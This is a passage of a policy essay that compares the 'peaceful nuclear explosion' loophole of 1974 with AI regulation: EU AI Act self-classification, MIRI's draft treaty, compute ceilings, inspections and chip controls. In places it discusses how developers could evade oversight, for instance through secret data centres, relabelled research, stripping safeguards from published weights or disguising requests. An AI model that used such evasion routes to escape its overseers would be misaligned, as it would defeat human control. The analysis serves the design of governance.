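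The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to a companion part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

It is less clear what happens when a customer does the connecting. Under the AI Act, someone who turns another company's product into a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the duties. The original company must help by supplying documents and technical access, but the amended text releases it from that obligation if it "has clearly specified" that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. It is fair to protect companies from customers who ignore their terms, but the exemption also means that a contractual restriction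 on use, like the one in Canada's agreement on CIRUS, can reduce a supplier's responsibilities whether or not anybody follows it.

A stricter rule would classify a model by what it could do once connected to ordinary software, as Aguirre's "passive" category does. Hardly any capable general model would then qualify as passive, and the rule would exclude many that people now use only to draft letters. A government might accept that result, but it should not expect the passive category to protect much of the existing industry.

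### When a provider chooses its own class

Article 6(3) of the AI Act already lets a company decide that its own system is not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions. A system is normally high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists in eight areas, including recruitment, credit, policing and border control. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

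- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned forms into text.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns, or departures from them, in past decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The provider makes this judgement itself. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate check of whether it is in fact risky. India similarly judged for itself whether it had kept its promise, but the Act sets tighter limits than Canada did.

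The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. The Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly. In one of its examples, a program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for may be exempt, because it does not evaluate the applicants. A program that scores files, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", goes beyond a procedural task. An official can check these distinctions by looking at the program's output.

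The provider must also write down its assessment before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement. Council of the EU papers present the change as reducing the burden on providers that had concluded their systems were not high-risk, while Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the EU's data protection bodies thought the change would undermine accountability and public trust. The law of July 2026 kept the requirement but removed from the entry the provider's short summary of its grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on sale.

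So the public will see that a company has exempted its system and which condition it relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. National authorities can still demand the full assessment. Dropping the public summary seems a poor way to reduce companies' work, because writing one takes little effort once the assessment is done. Researchers or competitors reading the summaries might also have spotted a doubtful claim that no official had time to examine.

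The law also lets the EU's AI Office inspect the premises of companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, order them to give access to the system, and fine them for misleading answers. It narrows the definition of a safety component as well. An AI system that meets this definition inside a product such as a lift can be classed as high-risk. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, whether a system has a safety function depends on its purpose "as determined by the provider". But a separate clause covers any system whose failure would endanger health or safety, whatever its provider intended.

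Companies have not yet had to rely on Article 6(3), because the high-risk duties for the listed uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. Even then, experience with the article will be only a partial guide to how well a ban would work. A company that wrongly exempts its recruitment software avoids some expense, and officials can correct the mistake later. A developer facing a ban would risk losing its whole product, so it would have a much stronger reason to interpret the conditions loosely, and a correction might come too late.

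### A research assistant put through five tests

Suppose a company trains a model on general writing and scientific papers, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sells it to drug companies as a "research assistant". It reads papers, suggests experiments and writes programs to analyse the results, and a scientist decides what to do with each answer. Everything the company says about the product is true. The model also matches human experts in most fields, including designing better ways to train AI, and can work for days without help when attached to ordinary software.

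| Test | Judged by the company's description | Judged by what the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Passes the AI Act, because helping scientists is not a listed use | Still passes |
| Application | Passes MIRI's draft, which encourages drug discovery | Fails, because its abilities are general |
| Autonomy | Passes, because people act on its answers | Fails Aguirre's test, because it can easily act alone |
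| Compute | Fails MIRI's ceiling, passes Aguirre's | The same |
| Capability | The description has no bearing | Fails, if testers try it on AI research |

The purpose test is working as designed when the model passes it, because the Act addresses harm to people from particular uses. If the company also sold the assistant to universities for ranking applicants, that use would be high-risk even though the model had not changed. The Act's presumption of "systemic risk" does not apply either, because the training run is too small.

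If the company applied for an exemption, the officials' decision would depend on whether they looked at its customers or its model. The customers are drug companies, and they pay for pharmaceutical work. But MIRI's exemption does not cover research that advances general abilities, and a careful official would notice that the company had built a general model and then found customers in one field. MIRI evidently expects such cases. The earlier treaty draft published with If Anyone Builds It provides for international auditors inside organisations with "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". Scher described verifying research bans as one of the plan's weak points.

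Whether the assistant counts as autonomous depends on the rule's wording. If the rule covers only systems that act without oversight, the assistant as sold does not count. If it also covers systems that can easily be made to do so, the assistant counts from the day of release. Because it is also general and as good as human experts, it would then have all three of Aguirre's properties, and the company would have needed permission to train it.

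Compute is the only one of the five that could have stopped the company before the model existed without relying on anyone's account of it. The training run is three times MIRI's ceiling. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a company could train an equally capable model at the ceiling after one year and at a third of it after two. Inspectors would still check the methods used in such a run, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is over 300 times the original run, so it would not have affected the company.

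A capability test would catch the model if the testers tried it on AI research as well as the chemistry its makers advertise. Testers also have to interpret the results. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range associated with one of the company's warning thresholds. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but under a ban, someone other than the developer would need to decide what an inconclusive result meant.

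### Why relabelling may be a smaller danger than it looks

The label did not fool many people in 1974. American analysts had predicted years earlier that India would use it, and Canada suspended nuclear co-operation within days. The label gave India a legal argument and friendlier governments a reason to respond mildly, but it did not cause the mild response. The United States had its own reasons to keep supplying Tarapur, and the label would not have protected India from governments determined to punish it.

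That suggests that a government concerned about AI should worry more about its own willingness to act than about relabelling. Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects and countries outside the agreement as the threats to their plan, and neither depends on how a system is described. A state that refuses to sign has no need to call its system a tool, just as India, which had not signed the NPT, could not break its Article II.

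Commercial AI is also harder to misdescribe than a nuclear device in a shaft. Ramanna's team was small and didn't need to sell the device. A company with a capable model wants to advertise it to customers and investors, which would contradict any claim to a regulator that the model was weak or narrow. Thousands of users would also soon discover what it could do. Anthropic had no commercial reason to hide that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same model, since the link makes the public version more attractive.

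Scher points to another difference from nuclear weapons. A state that builds a bomb gains an advantage over its rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owners too. A developer who believed this would have no reason to try to get one past a ban. But the developers most likely to try would be those who did not believe it, which weakens the argument. Scher also notes how much money is at stake, putting the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments banned under the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion and the stock-market value of the chip maker Nvidia alone at $4 trillion.

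A rule that tries to prevent every possible relabelling can also forbid too much. If officials treated any capable model as an agent because someone might connect it to other software, they would block a lot of useful work to prevent an evasion that may be rare. Article 6(3) exists for a similar reason, since a program that only files job applications falls within a sensitive area but is unlikely to harm anyone.

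These reassurances apply mainly to systems that companies sell. A developer could train a model and use it only inside the company, most obviously to help build its next model. The developer would then have no customers to discover what the model could do and no advertisements to contradict its account. The AI Act mostly does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market. To oversee such a model, regulators would depend on the company's staff, any inspectors they could send, and what the company chose to report, which is close to Canada's position at CIRUS.

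## Would the nuclear remedies work for AI?

After 1974, governments and suppliers tried or revived five remedies against the peaceful label. They defined the banned device without mentioning its purpose, inspected sites whatever the owner used them for, made buyers accept the supplier's reading of "peaceful" before delivery, offered explosions as a service, and finally abolished the exception for peaceful explosions. Agreeing on the meaning before delivery would carry over to AI fairly well. AI companies already sell their product as a service, which no nuclear power ever did with explosions. Abolition fits worst because peaceful explosions, unlike AI, turned out to be nearly useless.

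Scholars disagree about whether nuclear history can guide AI policy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Critics object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies build it, and that governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because nuclear history provides concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious plans that governments once took seriously. In her view, discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is a good reason to study the history, but it would apply whatever the research found, so it does not support any particular remedy.

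### Define the thing and ignore its purpose

The words "any nuclear explosive device" ruled out India's argument that its explosion was peaceful. This wording works partly because a nuclear explosion is a distinct physical event. In 1994 Congress could set the threshold at the energy of a pound of TNT released in an instant, and no power station or hospital machine comes near that.

MIRI's draft agreement does something similar with its ceiling on training compute. Scher and colleagues worded the definitions so that developers could not avoid the ceiling by relabelling their work. A developer must count either the operations it performed or their equivalent in a standard number format, whichever is higher, so changing the format cannot lower the total. All training of a model that existed before the agreement falls under a separate, lower limit, which stops a company from presenting a large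 new run as an update. The hardware rule covers any set of chips that could train or run AI and has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, whatever the chips were designed for.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) object that no feature of an AI system separates peaceful use from harmful use. A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They think nuclear technology has hard lines, because a country can run power reactors without producing bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes that contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research centre at Aachen. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line was, and that governments settled its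 position through negotiation.

India's case supports Röhrlich. Hardly anyone disputed that plutonium from CIRUS had gone into an explosive; the dispute was over whether that counted as peaceful use. The suppliers could end that dispute by moving the line to a physical fact that everyone recognised, but AI may not offer one. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its standing, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Any line drawn for AI is therefore a number that somebody chose. Scher and colleagues call most of their numbers guesses, and they would let the head of their proposed technical body change the limits at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both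 approved it.

Governments are already having this kind of argument about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person intervening. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the 2025 talks in Geneva. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. The Red Cross suggested adding a sentence to make clear that systems without lethal effects are still covered, which Israel and the United States initially supported. The sentence would do for "lethal" roughly what "other nuclear explosive devices" did for "nuclear weapons" in the NPT. Yet after more than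 ten years of talks, the states still had no agreed definition, though weapons should be easier to define than general-purpose software.

A device-based rule also depends on someone detecting the device. Seismographs abroad can record an underground explosion within minutes, but a training run is a long calculation inside a building that looks like other data centres, and nothing visible from outside shows when a model becomes dangerous.

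### Inspect whatever the declared purpose

India took its plutonium from the reactor that nobody inspected, although it had two inspected power stations. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and also found that inspection mattered a great deal. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed it. Inspectors are much worse at finding undeclared sites than at checking declared ones. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors established the breach afterwards.

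The inspections in MIRI's draft would go far beyond the yearly count of fuel elements at CIRUS. Most of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite come from the IAEA and two treaties on American and Soviet missiles, START I and the INF Treaty.

| Article | What inspectors would do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| V | Check every cluster above 16 H100s, which governments must declare within 120 days | Declared missile sites under START I |
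| VI | Follow new chips from the factory to a declared site | Monitoring of former missile factories under the INF Treaty |
| VII | Watch how the chips are used, through cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared jobs | The IAEA's 1,400 surveillance cameras |
| IX | Interview researchers and work inside high-risk organisations | The IAEA's interviews with plant operators |

If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Article VII in *If Anyone Builds It*, from the earlier version of the treaty, contains the same rule. This would reverse the situation at CIRUS, where the suppliers had to prove misuse and the reactor kept running while they argued.

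Engineers could also make the permitted use look different from the banned one. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow cables between chips would let people use existing models but not train large new ones. Hickey's study of the INF Treaty, one of the works Hatz reviews, recommends this sort of technical separation between permitted and restricted systems. It would give AI inspectors an advantage over anyone who watched a peaceful nuclear explosion, because the features that made a device civilian were hidden inside it.

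AI Frontiers doubts that chips can play the role in AI controls that plutonium and enriched uranium play in nuclear controls. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero are generally sceptical of the nuclear comparison but accept this part of it, because training an advanced model requires such chips and few countries can make them. In a 2023 study summarised by Hatz, Baker argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on hardware.

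Baker's argument is convincing for large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the size that matters would also keep shrinking. After three years, a single H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. The IAEA has never had to look for a smaller quantity every year, because a simple nuclear device still takes five to eight kilograms of plutonium.

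Research is harder to inspect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to verify a ban on it. He cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He regards a cluster that small as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so testing them properly takes more chips. An offender would therefore be tempted to use a large, monitored cluster eventually, where inspectors could look for undeclared training methods.

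Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. It would get worse if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because a hidden project would then need only the chips. Today it also needs human experts, whom governments can watch, interview or persuade to talk. He expects intelligence services and whistleblowers to help most in detecting covert work. As a model for rewarding whistleblowers, he suggests an American programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected in financial cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The history of Soviet biological weapons and of Iran's nuclear programme suggests that he is right about informants.

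### Projects that resemble banned research

Inspectors would find it hardest to judge organisations whose lawful work looks like the forbidden kind. Under MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, an office of the technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. The United States and China would then place permanent auditors in selected organisations, including those whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research and those that used to do AI research. In the earlier version, Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It*, the auditors came from the international agency, which could also track researchers' whereabouts. For tracking researchers, the MIRI draft keeps only the monitoring of who employs them.

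Resident inspectors are the part of the draft that deals most directly with relabelling. An auditor who sees the experiments every day does not have to rely on the product's name, so a company could hardly present general AI research as drug discovery for long. The practice is well established in the United States, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

But audits could spread the advanced training methods that the treaty is meant to contain, because they would put Chinese and American officials inside the organisations that know them. Observing peaceful nuclear explosions raised the same problem, because examining a device properly would have taught the observers its design. Audits could also expose companies' secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed method of checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty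 out of concern for proprietary information. Scher suggests having an AI system read an organisation's code and tell the inspectors only whether it found a violation. That would protect the secrets, but the inspectors would need to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

A cheaper measure on Scher's list would have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. This resembles a peaceful-use pledge with more signatures, and he concedes that it would not stop a highly competent violator. It would have more force than India's pledge if, like the American law on company accounts that he uses as a model, it made false certification a crime. He guesses that once restricted research became illegal, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls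 the figure speculative. The estimate would not apply to a government that had itself decided to break the agreement.

### Settle the meaning beforehand

Fourteen years after the heavy-water contract, the United States told India how it interpreted "peaceful purposes", and India was free to disagree. After the 1974 test, suppliers wrote their interpretation into the terms buyers had to accept before delivery. India accepted that interpretation in its 2008 agreement with the United States.

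For AI, the nearest equivalent is to register research before it starts. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations submit their plans to the inspecting authority for a ruling in advance. If banned research later came to light, either the authority had misjudged the plan or the researcher had avoided the process, which would clearly be an offence. Nobody could work openly for years under an unresolved interpretation of the rules, as India had by 1974. MIRI's draft also lets researchers and companies ask for a ruling on where the boundary lies.

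This remedy carries over well because it does not need a perfect definition, only an official who will answer and a rule that work waits for the answer. Its main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict what research will produce. Someone looking for a better way to read X-rays may find a cheaper way to train every kind of model. The draft provides secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries, but a company would have to report something worth a great deal of money and then stop using it. Review can also be slow, as it is at the American boards that approve experiments on people, though Scher hopes that automation would make reviews of AI research much faster.

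Advance consent works better if the supplier keeps some power after the sale. Canada had none over CIRUS, which ran on Indian uranium for decades after Canada withdrew. AI chip suppliers are better placed, because chips wear out or fall behind within a few years and customers have to come back for more. For this reason, MIRI's draft treats the machines that make chips more strictly than the chips. Chip sales between member countries would normally go through, but each sale of the machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that the agreement's council could disable remotely, which the earlier treaty text did not mention. They expect secure versions of on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and they warn that owners could probably get around current ones.

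That power ends once a model's weights are published. Anyone can then copy the model, and Klyman and Piliero point out that removing its safeguards by further training is easy and cheap. A licence that forbids harmful use of a published model would restrain users about as much as India's pledge restrained India. Unlike a nuclear exporter, the developer would have no reactor to visit and would not know how many users there were.

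Critics also doubt that governments could impose such conditions, because companies build AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) generally defends learning from arms control, but accepts that governments kept control of nuclear weapons, while the experts who shape AI rules often have money at stake. The difference is real, but governments have bound private industry by treaty before. In 1998, the United States passed a law applying the chemical weapons treaty's rules to its own companies. Governments that exported nuclear technology were not always united either, as Canada's foreign ministry found over CIRUS.

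Timing is a bigger worry. Suppliers rewrote their contracts after an explosion that nobody could deny, and several of the critics Hatz reviews say that AI has had no such shock. Röhrlich thinks people exaggerate the effect of shock in the nuclear case, since more than a decade passed between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA. That should not reassure anyone hoping to write AI rules early, because Canada left "peaceful purposes" undefined at Rajasthan even though it knew how India interpreted the term.

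### Sell the result and keep the machine

Article V offered customers the result of a nuclear explosion but not the device, and nobody ever bought such an explosion. AI companies constantly supply a comparable service. A customer sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. The company can also refuse a request, record it, or close the account.

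The comparison fails because AI customers can receive something dangerous. Nobody can turn a crater into a weapon, but an AI's answer may be a working computer program or a set of laboratory instructions. In its June 2025 critique, AI Frontiers considered it uncertain whether AI would teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help to people with only basic technical training. Keeping control of the weights does not prevent that, so the company must also check what people ask for. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an existing one. Users can also disguise forbidden requests as ordinary ones.

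Even so, the service model gives governments something to offer countries that accept limits. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation both help their members with peaceful uses, and Wasil and colleagues think AI agreements could attract members in the same way. Hatz's review includes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Atoms for Peace. In his plan, participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to states that stayed out.

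MIRI's draft would let people in non-member countries rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, although it notes that governments could withdraw even that access. The parties to the NPT faced the same choice in 1975 and decided to offer peaceful nuclear explosions to countries outside the treaty, apparently so that fewer of them would want to build their own. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI, where outsiders without access have a much stronger economic reason to build their own than they did with nuclear explosions.

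A buyer might still refuse to depend on the service. India told the Geneva committee in 1967 that it would rather import peaceful devices, provided the choice was its own. Canada later showed why that condition mattered. To punish India for using plutonium from CIRUS in the 1974 test, it cut off help to the Rajasthan power station, which was under inspection and had broken no rules. A hospital system or national bank that relied on a foreign model could lose it in the same way, over an unrelated dispute.

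Published weights would solve that problem, since nobody can take them back. McNamara sees the ease of copying AI as good news for the world's poorest regions. But the more freely companies publish their models, the less control the service approach provides. No proposal discussed here gives poorer countries secure access while keeping the weights in a few hands.

### Abolish the exception

The 1996 test-ban treaty ended the dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions by banning all nuclear explosions. Governments could accept this because both large peaceful programmes had already ended and conventional methods did most of the same jobs.

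The strictest AI version would drop every exemption above MIRI's ceiling on training compute, including those for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A still broader one would forbid capable general models altogether. The difference between the two technologies matters most here, because people wanted nuclear explosions for the holes they made, and dynamite, drilling or pressurised fluid could often make those instead. People want general AI because it can do many kinds of work, but that ability also makes it dangerous, so there is no safer substitute. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in almost every industry.

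Scher and colleagues can answer that their agreement would leave today's models running and give up only stronger ones. That is a smaller loss than it first appears, although nobody knows which medicines or discoveries the stronger models would have produced. Governments tried peaceful explosions for thirty years before giving them up, whereas an early ban on more capable AI would have to rely on a forecast.

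The test ban also keeps an exception in name while making it very hard to use. China obtained a review clause that could permit peaceful explosions only if every party agreed and the explosions brought no military benefit. Under MIRI's looser draft, a technical body could exempt activities that its head considered safe, unless the United States or China objected, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing before it began. Either government could therefore block a false claim of safety research, but other countries would at first have no veto. The exemptions for self-driving vehicles and medical systems carry less risk, because inspectors can check whether such a system does anything else.

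An AI ban would also need conditions for ending it. Argentina and Brazil gave up peaceful nuclear explosives for as long as such devices could not be technically distinguished from weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their limits on AI once researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend, and there are strong protections against misuse. The Argentine and Brazilian condition concerned a fact about physics that seems unlikely to change. Meeting the AI conditions would be a matter of expert judgement, and companies waiting to resume work would put heavy pressure on the experts.

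### What strict rules would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information.

Governments could also abuse their powers of inspection. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secured workplaces where staff may not bring their own devices, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that governments could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly. He judges rewards for whistleblowers to be the least risky, which is a good reason to start with them, and with registration, before moving on to anything more intrusive.

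Critics of the nuclear comparison would avoid most of these drawbacks by regulating what people do with AI. AI Frontiers proposes working through bodies that already set standards for medicines, aircraft or telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on limits to behaviour, such as the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. They would also require companies to assess risks before releasing a system, and would use access to chips to control who can build the most advanced models. Standards for each industry make sense for a diagnostic program or an autopilot. But a rule about behaviour depends on someone seeing the behaviour, and at CIRUS Canada had only a promise about use.

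Strict rules would also divide countries into those that have advanced AI and those that may only rent it. India objected to a similar division in the 1960s, when it argued that a ban on peaceful devices should bind every country or none. MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT on this point, because its ceiling on training would apply to American and Chinese companies as well as everyone else's.

The same complaint applies to other parts of the draft. Only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first, each with a veto. Military and intelligence sites could receive lighter physical inspection, and Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might think this unfair. Hatz reports a similar warning from Boudreaux, who studied why the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux concluded that rivals will not see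 a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

It is also unclear whether the leading country would accept such a plan. Bruun and colleagues report that when the United Nations launched a dialogue on AI governance in September 2025, partly to narrow the gap in AI capacity between countries, the United States stayed away. The day before, it had told the Security Council that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

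The limits would also work like the NPT's cut-off date, which denies the status of nuclear-weapon state to any country that first exploded a nuclear device after 1966. Companies that had trained models above the ceiling before the agreement took effect could go on running and selling them, while nobody else could train an equal, including countries that began building their own AI too late. Some of those models are public, which reduces the effect, but the owners of the best ones could keep them private.
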